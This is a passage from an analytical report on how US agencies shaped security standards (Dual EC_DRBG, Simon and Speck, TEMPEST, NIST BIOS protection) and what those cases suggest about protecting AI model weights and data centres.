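John Kelsey, one of those authors, had written in an internal draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "the NSA guys". In October 2004 he emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, to ask where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for a random private key. He added that *Q* could also have been generated by an open procedure, but the NSA had vetoed that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he had not seen why this was significant.

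In 2005 Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, told the American drafting committee about the attack. By Kelsey's account, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST added instructions for generating new points but advised against doing so, and products that needed certification had to use the NSA's points.

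Two cryptographers connected with the Canadian company Certicom also described the back door, and ways to avoid it, in a patent application filed in January 2005. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard, but hardly anyone noticed. In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, explained the possible back door at a large cryptography conference. Schneier then wrote a magazine article urging people not to use Dual EC. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard.

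### Disclosure and withdrawal

On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on files that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, and that the agency privately called its campaign for the standard "a challenge in finesse". Dual EC turned out to be in dozens of commercial products, though cryptographers had thought since 2007 that nobody used it. It was the default random number generator in BSAFE, a software library from RSA Security. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default.

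NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the first reports. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015. NIST also had outside experts review its dealings with the NSA. The resulting report, in July 2014, recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice itself and reject it where necessary. Kelsey's note about the limit of his competence shows why this was needed, since an institute with too few experts may still have to rely on the agency at the crucial point, however widely it consults the public.

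George, by then retired from the NSA, gave the agency's side in May 2014, saying it had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow. He said he had also challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and that nobody had done so.

A group that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen had posted such an experiment the month before. They replaced the standard points in several widely used software libraries with points for which they knew *d*, then attacked the encrypted connections that websites use. With 16 processors, they could recover the generator's secret in under three seconds for one version of BSAFE and in about an hour for another.

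Someone else can also take over a back door of this design. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual EC with Juniper's own *Q*, which somebody had replaced in 2012. Anyone who knew the *d* matching the new *Q* could then have read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

Nobody has published the *d* for the NSA's points or any document that shows the agency has it. Project Bullrun, a website where researchers collect material on Dual EC, leaves open whether its creators built in a back door deliberately. The circumstantial evidence is still strong, because the veto on an open *Q*, the ban on discussing it and the payment to RSA are hard to explain unless the back door was deliberate. Bernstein and colleagues also point to a change that NIST made in March 2007. The 2006 version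 let users mix in extra data, which in many cases happened to block the attack. The new version added a step that made the attack work again. The official reason was to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's secret, but a simpler change would have done that without helping an attacker.

### Two ciphers the committee refused

The NSA published Simon and Speck in 2013 as ciphers for small devices with little computing power. In 2014 the US delegation proposed them to SC 27, which had accepted Dual EC a decade earlier. According to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, an international standard would have made it easier for the Defense Department to buy secure equipment commercially. The agency had certified the largest versions for its own National Security Systems, and counted more than 70 outside papers supporting its view that the ciphers were secure. It also attested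 that it knew of no technique that would let anyone, including itself, exploit them.

Menn (2017), in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Menn "I don't trust the designers" and cited the Snowden files. Schneier (2017) quoted the remark with approval in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*. When Menn asked whether the NSA could beat the ciphers, its officials answered "We firmly believe they are secure", according to a copy of the article on the Interesting People mailing list.

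The objectors also had technical complaints. Designers of a new cipher normally explain their choices and list the attacks they tried. The NSA provided no such account for four years, and the one it circulated in 2017 relied mainly on what outsiders had already published.

The sharpest dispute was about the number of rounds. Cryptanalysts usually break a version of a cipher with fewer rounds first, and the remaining rounds are the full cipher's security margin. The NSA wrote that every version of Simon and Speck had a margin above 25%. Committee members calculated from the agency's own figures that no version of Speck had a margin above about 18%, and that several versions of Simon were below 25%. The NSA replied that the members had treated a very cautious estimate for Simon as exact, and it halved the estimate.

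Delegates also asked whether the agency had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of others. The NSA's representatives would not answer. The attestation in the information paper, which the NSA issued after the project had ended, comes closest to a reply, but nobody outside the agency could check it. It refers to techniques that would allow someone to exploit the ciphers, which need not include partial attacks that would worry a careful designer.

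The NSA dropped the smaller versions of the ciphers in the hope of a compromise. It won three ballots, by 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8, with many abstentions, but the committee's rules call for consensus and the opposition persisted. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The committee stressed that the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security.

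If the NSA was telling the truth, the refusal meant that makers of small devices lost an efficient cipher because of what the agency had done with a different standard. But in November 2018 another ISO and IEC committee published standards for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A catalogue entry shows that ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024.

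### Why help and sabotage look alike

In 1976, an outside engineer who examined the DES S-boxes saw numbers that the NSA had influenced and would not explain. The same was largely true of the constants *P* and *Q* in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. Because the NSA both protects communications and intercepts them, it could plausibly have wanted to strengthen or weaken either standard, and a helpful agency has nearly as much reason to keep quiet as a hostile one.

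The agency's silence is only weak evidence of sabotage, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of sabotage. Suppose also that a saboteur always hides the reasons for a design, and that an honest agency with secrets to protect hides them nine times in ten. Learning that the agency will not explain the design should then raise the engineer's estimate only from 10% to 11%.

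Refusing a check is much stronger evidence of sabotage when the check would have been harmless. Suppose that an honest agency would reject an open procedure for choosing the constants one time in ten, perhaps because devices with the old constants are already in use, and that a saboteur would always reject it. A refusal should then raise a 10% suspicion of sabotage to about 53%. The NSA had an honest reason not to explain the S-boxes in 1976, because the explanation would have revealed a powerful attack. Generating a new *Q* in the open would have revealed nothing about how the agency breaks foreign codes.

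It also matters who could exploit a flaw. George argued that DES "had to be as good as advertised" because American banks and the US government were going to depend on it. That argument is reasonable for the S-boxes, since the Soviet Union might also have found any weakness there. It is much weaker for Dual EC, because only someone who held *d* could exploit the flaw, and the NSA could expect to keep *d* to itself.

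Most of the agencies' advice on AI offers little opportunity for a backdoor. For example, requiring two people to approve access to model weights gives the NSA no access of its own, so a company can safely follow the rule without knowing the reason for it. A recommendation to protect the weights with a particular encryption device or algorithm calls for more evidence, because the device or algorithm could contain a backdoor.

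### What outsiders can check

Designers can publish their criteria so that others can test the design against them, as Coppersmith eventually did for the DES S-boxes. One criterion is that changing a single input bit must change at least two output bits. A computer can check this almost instantly, since the eight tables give only 1,536 cases. Outsiders had worked out several of the criteria from the tables as early as 1976. Such a test confirms that a design meets its makers' criteria, but not that the criteria cover every attack, as linear cryptanalysis showed. It also requires the designers to reveal what they were guarding against, which the NSA was unwilling to do for DES.

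Constants can come from a procedure that everyone can repeat. The Certicom patent application describes one for Dual EC, which hashes an arbitrary text and turns the hash into a coordinate of *Q*. Nobody, including the person who picked the text, would then know how *Q* relates to *P*. This would have removed the suspicion about Dual EC with almost no effort.

The same method gives weaker assurance if an agency secretly knows that a few constants are weak, because it can try one innocent-looking procedure after another until one produces a weak constant. Twenty yes-or-no choices, such as which text and which hash function to use, give more than a million procedures. If one constant in a million is weak, the agency has a better than even chance of finding a procedure that produces a weak one. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016), a lecture framed as advice to saboteurs, points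 to a companion paper on manipulating elliptic-curve standards.

NIST took a third approach when it needed a successor to DES. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a design, and the cryptographers who entered spent the next few years attacking one another's ciphers in public. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. The entrants had a strong incentive to find flaws in rival ciphers, and the NSA did not design any of the candidates. But a contest can reveal only the weaknesses its participants are able to find, so an agency that secretly knew of a flaw in one entry could still quietly argue for that entry.

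A contest also needs enough skilled people outside government, and in the 1970s there were hardly any. The bureau's first call for ciphers in 1973 brought so few responses that it had to issue a second. George credits DES with changing this by giving outsiders a serious cipher to practise on, which ended the NSA's monopoly.

The gap between secret and public knowledge seems to have narrowed as a result. Outsiders published differential cryptanalysis about 16 years after IBM's team knew of it. They took three years to explain the correction to SHA. They found the possible back door in Dual EC before NIST published the standard. These are only the cases that came to light, so they cannot show how much the NSA still knows that outsiders do not. In all of them, outsiders could study the full text of the standard.

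## TEMPEST: emission limits that stay classified

The American and NATO limits on stray signals from computers are classified, so outsiders cannot examine them as they did the encryption standards. TEMPEST, the name for those limits, began as the NSA's cover name for the leakage of such signals. The signals travel through the air as radio waves or sound, or along power cables, telephone lines and water pipes, and can reveal the text that a machine is displaying or encrypting.

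### An accident in a wartime laboratory

According to NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal history from 1972 that the agency declassified in 2007, a Bell Telephone researcher discovered by accident that an encryption machine could leak the messages it encrypted. The US Army and Navy used the machine, a mixing device from Bell, to encrypt teleprinter messages during the Second World War. While testing one, the researcher noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine stepped, and he could read the original message from the spikes.

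The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this in the field, so Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre on Varick Street in New York. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later had recovered about 75% of the text. Bell then built a shielded version of the mixer, but the casing trapped heat and made maintenance harder. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. The radius of that zone is only about 50 feet, so Bell's engineers would have been outside it.

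After the war the people who knew about the problem left, and the Army dispersed or destroyed the files. The CIA rediscovered the leak in 1951, on the same model of mixer. A new rule required stations to control the area for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten machines at once to obscure the signals, or obtain a waiver. The NSA's historian admits that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". The agency thought it was the most that the majority of stations could manage, but anyone who saw only the rule could have mistaken it for a measured safe distance.

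The history also contains a good argument for keeping limits secret. In 1954 the Soviet Union published standards for radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters produced less interference. The obvious explanation is that Soviet engineers had found the same leak. American specialists began to wonder when they saw the limits, even though the Soviets gave no reason for them.

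### A television in a car park

The subject disappeared from the open literature in the 1970s and came back in 1985, as Ross Anderson recounts in his textbook chapter *Emission Security*. Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch post and telephone company, revived it. Computer screens then built up their picture line by line, much as televisions did, so an ordinary television could pick up the stray signal and show the same picture. The signal lacked only the timing pulses that hold the image still. Van Eck wrote in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that a circuit costing about $15 could supply them.

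In van Eck's tests, the text was clear at about 50 metres from screens in plastic cases and 10 metres from those in metal ones. He estimated that the range could reach a kilometre under the best conditions. His team also parked a car outside an office and photographed the text they picked up from a word processor inside. The Dutch radio service had already received complaints from people whose televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

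All the screens complied with the international interference limits then in preparation. Van Eck could learn little about the stricter military limits beyond the names of an American and a NATO standard, and the fact that approved American products needed government permission for export or public sale. He guessed that the military limits were too strict for ordinary offices, since shielding could double or triple the price of a screen. He instead proposed drawing the lines of the picture in a scrambled order that changed with a key, which would cost about $20 a screen. This would not stop a well-equipped spy, but he thought it adequate for most offices.

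### Testing against a number the buyer cannot see

A company that wants to sell TEMPEST equipment needs the clearances to read the standard. An approved laboratory then runs the product and searches for emissions that vary with the data inside it. Cryptome (1999) published a transcript of part of the 1992 American test standard. The standard requires laboratories to record every such emission, whether above or below the limit. If an emission is below the limit, the laboratory normally need not work out whether an eavesdropper could learn anything from it. A pass therefore shows only that the emissions were below a classified limit.

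The buyer sees a certificate and a protection level. NATO's product standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. According to public accounts, Level A is meant to protect against an eavesdropper about a metre away, Level B against one about 20 metres away and Level C against one about 100 metres away. A companion standard sorts rooms into zones so that a buyer can match equipment to the space around it. One supplier's page, *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*, promotes zoning as a way to avoid putting expensive Level A equipment everywhere.

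Buyers can estimate the ratio between the Level A and Level C limits, but not the limits themselves. In open air, the strength of a radio field is inversely proportional to distance, so a device meant to be secure against an eavesdropper 100 metres away can emit a field roughly 100 times stronger than one meant to be secure at one metre.

This works quite well for a buyer who trusts the agencies. A TEMPEST level is definite enough to write into a contract, whereas the April 2024 guidance on deploying AI has only half a sentence on emanations and no requirement that can be tested. The difficulty is getting access. An older overview from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, divides approved American devices into three types, and only the third is for general commercial use.

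### A limit worked out in public

In the 2005 paper *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, tried to derive a limit without using classified information. He explains that civilian interference rules were no use as a starting point. The main international standard, CISPR 22, protects radio and television reception, so it keeps a device's emissions well below the strength of a broadcast. It also tolerates strong pulses if they are rare enough not to annoy listeners. But an eavesdropper can tune to a quiet part of the spectrum, where the signal competes only with background noise.

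Kuhn therefore started from the noise at the eavesdropper's receiver and calculated the strongest signal a screen could emit without exceeding that noise when it arrived. He used decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 20 decibels means a field ten times stronger. The table gives his figures for laboratory measurements taken one metre from the screen over a 50-megahertz band.

| Assumption | Decibels |
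|---|---|
| Background noise at a quiet rural site | 27 |
| The eavesdropper is 30 metres away | +30 |
| One or two walls weaken the signal | +5 |
| The eavesdropper's receiver adds its own noise | +10 |
| A directional antenna, small enough to hide in a van, strengthens the signal | −16 |
| Averaging 32 repeated images strengthens it further | −15 |
| Strongest permitted field (relative to one microvolt per metre) | 41 |

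After adjustment for distance and bandwidth, the limit is 61 decibels below the civilian limit in CISPR 22, so the field has to be about 1,100 times weaker.

By Kuhn's figures, a room with 60 decibels of shielding would protect ordinary office equipment from an eavesdropper 30 metres away. Protecting it from someone 30 centimetres from the wall would take 100 decibels, which is the figure in an NSA specification for shielded enclosures. The match is encouraging for this part of his reasoning, but Kuhn knew the NSA's figure and chose the 30-centimetre distance himself.

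The table's last assumption, that an eavesdropper would combine at most 32 copies of the same image, is more doubtful. Adding 32 copies together increases the signal 32-fold but the random noise less than sixfold. With 1,024 copies, the eavesdropper would gain another 15 decibels, enough to do as well in open air from about 170 metres as from 30 metres with 32 copies. Kuhn thought 32 was a fair limit because it is hard to aim an antenna and match the screen's timing without a visible picture as a guide, but an agency that does this regularly would know whether he was right.

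Outsiders may also be unaware of whole kinds of leak. Kuhn's calculation covers radio signals from screens, and probably other fast digital signals, but not sound or low-frequency magnetic fields. The NSA's declassified history still has the headings "Seismics" and "Flooding", but censors have removed most of the text beneath them. When Kuhn wrote, freedom-of-information requests had produced only terminology and well-known test methods, not the emission limits or the studies behind them.

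### What the secrecy costs

Kuhn's main complaint was about the effect of secrecy on ordinary products. Only a few cleared defence contractors can work to the standard, so the companies that make most computers never learn about cheap fixes they could have built in early. Buyers can't tell whether a level suits their risks and budget. Researchers are reluctant to enter a field where they must first reinvent what others already know. Kuhn wanted an international standard based entirely on published data, partly so that the interests of eavesdropping agencies could not affect its compromises.

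Deliberate weakening seems less of a worry here than it was for Dual EC. The main users of TEMPEST equipment are NATO governments, so an agency that loosened the limits would expose its own side. Honest mistakes are a greater danger, since few people can notice them. The 200-foot zone was an administrative compromise, and the public learned this only half a century later.

Independent oversight has also been thin. In *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum for Senator Ron Wyden, Jaikaran and Benson (2026) report that they found no uniform policy across the US government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the Defense Department's programme in 1986 but, as far as they could tell, did not assess whether the countermeasures worked. They found no later GAO review of any agency's programme. In a March 2026 letter, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown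 asked GAO for a new review and asked whether the government could publish more without endangering sources and methods (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026).

Classifying the limits keeps attackers from learning exactly how much signal a certified machine may still emit, but a foreign service with good engineers can estimate it by buying similar equipment and repeating Kuhn's reasoning. A civilian manufacturer has less reason to make that effort.

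### Holding an AI data centre to the rule

At least one current proposal would apply TEMPEST rules to AI companies. For the highest security level, the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires shielding and filtered power in line with the 1992 American standard, whose limits are missing from the public copy. A laboratory without government contracts would therefore have to meet limits it cannot read. The draft also builds on a control in NIST's public catalogue that requires organisations to follow national emissions policy according to how sensitive or classified their information is. A private company's model weights normally have no classification, and the task force has not yet decided which TEMPEST zone the draft's secure rooms should belong to.

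For such a rule to work, the government would have to choose a level for model weights and give cleared staff or consultants access to the limits. Someone would also have to inspect the finished building, a task the draft currently leaves to the company's own security chief. A contract could impose the duty, since the Defense Department's purchasing rules already refer to TEMPEST. Jaikaran and Benson found no federal law aimed at the problem in consumer goods generally.

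NIST may eventually offer a public alternative. Existing data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The draft in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computing environment and leaves buildings to a separate initiative. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) listed July talks on the task force's draft and on a wider framework from NIST's AI centre.

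It is less clear how much an AI company should spend on this. Jaikaran and Benson point out that ordinary hacking usually works, so few attackers need an antenna. They add that data centres already get some protection from distance and from the many machines running at once. Van Eck's experiments are a reason for caution about relying on the number of machines, because crowding screens together did not hide them. Each screen's signal was strongest at its own frequencies, so a listener could still pick one out. Thousands of identical AI processors might hide one another better, but that would need to be measured.

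Model weights are also protected from accidental leaks by their large size, though not necessarily from deliberate ones. Kuhn acknowledged that malicious software might broadcast data in a carefully encoded form, which his limit was not designed to stop. Before any averaging, his limit leaves the signal at the eavesdropper's antenna at about 3% of the noise power. By the standard formula for a noisy channel's capacity, bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise), a 50-megahertz band could still in theory carry about 2.2 million bits per second. At that rate, the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take 33 days to transmit. Real software could hardly control a computer's emissions precisely enough to reach that rate, but a limit suited to accidental leaks could still be far too loose for an infected machine. Outsiders do not know whether the classified limits account for deliberate leaks.

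*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses the same kind of reasoning in public. The paper tries to list every physical route by which data could leave a building, then suppress the capacity of each one. Its author admits that calling the list complete is a strong claim and asks readers to find what is missing, which only people with clearances can do for the classified standard.

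## The firmware warning that led to a public standard

Only people with clearances can see the TEMPEST limits and most of the reasoning behind them. In 2010 US officials handled a threat to personal computers differently. They secretly briefed a few chief executives on it, and about a year later NIST released a public guideline for defending against such attacks. Whether the briefing led to the guideline is less certain, because much of the story comes from officials who had reasons to present it favorably.

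### What the BIOS does

The Basic Input/Output System, or BIOS, is the first software that a PC's main processor runs when the computer is turned on. It is stored on a memory chip on the motherboard rather than on the hard disk, and software of this sort is called firmware. The BIOS tests the memory and other parts, then finds the operating system on disk and starts it. Manufacturers release new versions to fix faults, so the chip has to be rewritable.

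An attacker who overwrites the BIOS with junk data leaves the processor without startup instructions, so the PC can't load even a repair program. A spy would rather hide a program in the BIOS and leave the machine working. Cooper, Polk and colleagues (2011) explain in *BIOS Protection Guidelines* that such a program runs before the operating system or any antivirus software, and can infect the PC again after the owner wipes or replaces the disk.

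Engineers knew about both dangers before 2010. The CIH virus, discovered in 1998, tried to overwrite the BIOS on PCs with one common Intel chipset, and repairing the damage meant removing the BIOS chip and reprogramming it elsewhere. In 2009, Anibal Sacco and Alfredo Ortega of Core Security Technologies showed how to plant code in a BIOS that accepted updates without checking who had written them.

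### A top-secret clearance for one day

The briefing took place in the Enduring Security Framework, a working group of officials and companies. The NSA and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began setting it up in October 2008, and its leaders first met in January 2009. A booklet from the Enduring Security Framework (2024) describes its three layers. Chief executives and very senior officials set the direction. A second group, which includes the NSA's director and companies' chief technology officers, picks the problems. Panels of specialists then work on one problem each. The Framework had 13 industry members in 2010 and 34 by 2023.

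The deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, described the meetings in a magazine article in 2010, according to Pellerin's *Lynn* (2010). What officials said there was classified, and the best public account comes from participants who spoke to American public radio for GBH's *Cyber Briefings Scare the Bejeezus Out of CEOs* (2012). They recall a session in spring 2010 for the heads of companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard. Each executive received a top-secret clearance for one day, and officials told them, "We can turn your computer into a brick."

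The warning came from research into a design flaw in American computers that could let an attacker update the firmware remotely and make the machine useless. The manufacturers already knew about the flaw but had not realised that anyone could use it to destroy a PC. Their oversight is a little surprising after the CIH virus, though CIH relied on weaknesses that newer machines no longer had. The companies then ordered changes to their computers, and no damage occurred.

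So the briefing seems to have changed the executives' view of the risk more than their engineers' knowledge of the remedy. An invented example shows why that could matter. If protecting the BIOS adds $1 to the cost of a PC, and replacing a bricked PC costs $600, protection pays for itself once the chance of an attack on any one machine exceeds 1 in 600. Manufacturers could learn from published research that the attack was possible, but got little help from it in judging whether the chance was that high. An official with access to intelligence might know whether it was.

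The drawback of a one-day clearance is that the executive can order a change at the company but may not tell uncleared engineers the secret behind it. The engineers have to find their own reasons or do as they are told. They also cannot check whether the officials exaggerated, and one government participant cheerfully told the radio reporter, "We scare the bejeezus out of them."

### What NIST asked for

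The Enduring Security Framework's BIOS panel, which ran from September 2010 to June 2011, wrote requirements for PCs and servers. In April 2011, NIST published its own guideline for desktops and laptops, Special Publication 800-147, which relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the PC uses the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the update.

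Cooper and colleagues set these main requirements:

- The PC must refuse any update without a valid signature. It keeps the public key and the checking program in a protected place, which NIST calls the root of trust for update.
- The PC must lock the memory that holds the BIOS before it runs any software that an attacker could have changed.
- No other component may get around the check, for example by writing directly to the BIOS chip.

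A manufacturer may add a second way to update the BIOS, for first installation or repair, but this method must require someone to be physically present at the machine.

The requirements depend on one another, because a signature check is useless if a network card can write to the chip while bypassing the check. The order of events also matters. NIST cites researchers who defeated a BIOS that accepted only signed updates. Before the BIOS had locked the memory, they exploited a flaw in how it handled an unsigned part of the update file.

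The guideline is less strict about old versions. An attacker can install an old, correctly signed BIOS with a known vulnerability, and NIST says only that the update mechanism "should" prevent this.

NIST gave its reasons in full, and none depends on intelligence. It cited CIH, the published research, and the industry's move to UEFI, a common specification for boot firmware. Older BIOSes differed so much that an attacker had to tailor malicious code to particular models, but a shared design would make it easier to attack many models at once. Andrew Regenscheid, who co-wrote the guideline, explained the timing in Route Fifty's *Your PC's trusty BIOS could make an attractive cyber target* (2011): "We saw we had an opportunity to influence the next generation."

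An engineer who distrusted the NSA could therefore judge the whole guideline. It contains no unexplained constants like those in Dual EC, and manufacturers hold the private keys. A spy agency could still steal a key or press a manufacturer to hand one over, but the guideline doesn't make that easier.

The guideline does not cover tampering before delivery or physical replacement of the chip. The NSA was using the first of these methods at the time. According to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, an NSA document from June 2010 describes staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, planting devices that report back, and sending the equipment on to its buyers. The omission is little reason for suspicion, since signed updates cannot stop someone who has opened the machine, and NIST states this limit plainly. But the NSA could support the guideline without giving up one of its most productive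 ways of gaining access to equipment.

### From guideline to purchasing rule

NIST's guideline was not binding outside the government. In March 2012 DHS told federal agencies to require compliant BIOS protection in new PCs from 1 October, "to the extent possible" (Stempfley, 2012, *Protected BIOS for New Procurements of Desktop and Laptop Computers*). Agencies could keep their old machines until they were due for replacement. In Computerwoche's *New BIOS security standards aimed at fighting rootkit attacks*, Regenscheid said the Defense Department had issued similar instructions.

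By then the products existed. Dell's *Securing Government IT from the Ground Up*, a company post apparently from mid-2011, advertised that Dell's full range of business PCs already met the guideline. Dell had probably started work on compliance before April, which fits the story of the briefing, though NIST's public draft would also have given the company advance notice.

NIST extended the same principles to servers in a companion guideline, which NIST (2014) summarised in a bulletin. The original guideline became the source for an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — BIOS Protection Guidelines* (2015). Publication also made the fix available to companies that US officials could hardly have briefed. The chief executive of Lenovo, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest PC makers, was unlikely to get a US top-secret clearance, but the company's engineers could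 download the guideline.

In 2015 researchers got past these protections on many machines and planted their own code, according to Schneier on Security's *BIOS Hacking* (2015). Manufacturers reuse one another's BIOS code, so a vulnerability in one product often appeared in others. NIST had warned that its guideline could not guarantee a fault-free BIOS.

### The plot on television

In December 2013, six months after Edward Snowden's first leaks, the NSA gave a more dramatic version to the American programme *60 Minutes*. Debora Plunkett, who ran the agency's cyber defence, said that an analyst had seen a foreign state planning to develop and use a way to destroy computers. The attack would have been disguised as a software update, and Plunkett said it "could literally take down the U.S. economy". The NSA did not name the state. The script, CBS News' *NSA speaks out on Snowden, spying* (2013),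 attributes the plot to China, citing unnamed experts.

Security researchers objected at once. In Errata Security's *How we know the 60 Minutes NSA interview was crap* (2013), Robert Graham pointed out that the account had no technical details and that any malicious software with enough access could ruin a BIOS. He thought there was "probably some real event behind this", but that it might have been only an analyst reading boasts on a Chinese hacking forum and the NSA warning Dell. InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts* reported that another researcher, Dan Kaminsky, thought such an attack was possible but said that "nobody knows" whether this one happened.

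A later objection, in emptywheel's *Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up?* (2017), is weaker. The post examined a notice in which the NSA told Congress what classified information it had released, apparently for the programme. The readable parts do not mention a BIOS plot, but they mention efforts to "mitigate cyber threats", which could cover it, and other passages are redacted. The post also argued that China would not wreck an economy on which its own depended. That is a good reason to doubt that China would attack in peacetime, but it could still have prepared the means to do so, as states often build weapons they hope never to use.

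Parts of the affair are on record from before the Snowden leaks, so the NSA did not invent all of it in response. The radio report dates from May 2012. In emails from the same year, the NSA's director, Gen. Keith Alexander, credited the Enduring Security Framework with a major role in stopping BIOS attacks, according to ITPro's *Leaked emails show NSA's close ties with Google*. However, the radio report traces the warning to research on a design flaw and does not mention a foreign plot.

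The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019) reproduces a top-secret page on BIOS threats from Snowden's files, taken from the American spy agencies' internal encyclopedia as it stood in March 2012. The page cites a May 2010 analysis of a malicious BIOS program and a military bulletin from June on similar malware, and it lists a "BIOS Action Plan". So American agencies were worried about the BIOS at about the time of the briefing, and they were looking at what appear to be real Chinese and Russian examples.

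Yet the page describes those examples as tools for stealthy, lasting espionage. It does not mention a plan to destroy computers worldwide, though one report in its notes concerns a probable Chinese military contractor that was developing "network attack capabilities". Spying and sabotage are also technically close because, according to the page, a spy who plants code in a BIOS without knowing the exact machine is much more likely to stop the machine from starting. An analyst could have found a spying tool and reasonably warned that it might brick PCs, and later retellings could have exaggerated the warning. That would reconcile most of the accounts, but no public document confirms it.

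*How Many Million BIOSes Would You Like To Infect* notes that leaked files show the NSA could itself infect BIOSes from at least 2008. Participants told the radio reporter that the briefings covered some of America's own cyberweapons, on the theory that other countries could build the same things. The "secret" in 2010 may have been partly about what the NSA could do.

### Whether the briefing caused the guideline

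The documents show that agencies studied BIOS malware in May and June 2010, the industry panel began in September, NIST published its guideline in April 2011, and DHS turned the guideline into a purchasing rule in 2012. The public has only officials' word that a state meant to destroy computers and that the manufacturers' changes stopped it.

No public document shows that the panel passed anything to NIST. The framework's booklet credits the framework with guidance to NIST on software development in 2022, but its entry on the BIOS does not mention NIST. In its acknowledgements, NIST thanks colleagues and people who commented on the draft but does not name the NSA or the framework. Their absence from the acknowledgements proves little, because the framework did not put its name to a public document until 2021.

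NIST could have written the guideline without secret help. The research was public, the industry was changing its firmware anyway, and Regenscheid called the subject "a new focus for us". The briefing is more likely to have affected how quickly manufacturers complied. Regenscheid said manufacturers had not applied strong BIOS controls uniformly before, although digital signatures were decades old.

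Several conditions made compliance easier. A small number of companies made most of the world's PCs, and fewer still wrote the BIOS code, so officials could gather much of the industry in one room. The fix made sense to people who didn't know the secret. NIST was ready to document it, and the government bought enough computers to make manufacturers care. Buyers got the protection with their next PC and had to do very little else.

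### How well frontier AI companies fit

The companies that build the most capable AI models are also few enough to brief in one room. Some already have a connection to the framework. Officials invited the heads of Google and Microsoft to its classified briefings, according to emails described in EPIC's *New Documents Reveal Close Ties Between NSA and Tech Companies* (2014). OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when Alexander wrote to Google in 2012, but in 2026 the government ordered officials to build closer ties with AI companies. The framework's 2024 booklet lists edge computing and international standards as future topics, but not AI.

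NIST looks reasonably ready because its AI centre helped write the October 2026 practices on control incidents. There are also good public reasons for many protections for model weights, such as two-person control.

The disruption to work is a bigger obstacle. A PC maker could add signed updates to its next model with little other change, but an AI laboratory that moves its weights to an isolated network slows its researchers every day and may fall behind a rival that does not. A frightening briefing might persuade one chief executive to accept that, but it would work better if every competitor heard the same warning and followed the same published rule.

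The one-day clearance would work for some warnings about AI but not others. A chief executive could order staff to replace an unsafe encryption device without giving a reason. But if a foreign intelligence service had already broken into the laboratory's network, the security team would need to know which traces to look for, so its members would need lasting clearances of their own.

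## The AI security playbook and its classified annex

In 2025, members of the US Congress proposed that the NSA's AI centre write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states, with the option of putting the sensitive parts in a classified annex. The playbook would have been a more lasting way to get secret knowledge to AI companies than briefing their chief executives. Congress passed a much shorter version that December, without the name, the deadlines or the annex. Almost a year later, the NSA does not appear to have published anything under it.

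### From playbook to guidance

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in the House of Representatives on 11 June 2025. The bill would have required the NSA to identify the weak points of advanced data centres and AI developers, work out which components or ideas would help a rival most if stolen, and set out ways to prevent their theft. The agency would also have had to identify any level of security that would need "substantial involvement" by the government, as RAND thought its highest level probably would. For such levels, the NSA would have had to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside "a highly secure governmental environment".

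To prepare the playbook, the NSA would have interviewed experts, held roundtables and visited laboratories. The bill exempted this work from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires balanced membership and open meetings, so the agency could have consulted the largest AI companies in private without hearing from their smaller competitors.

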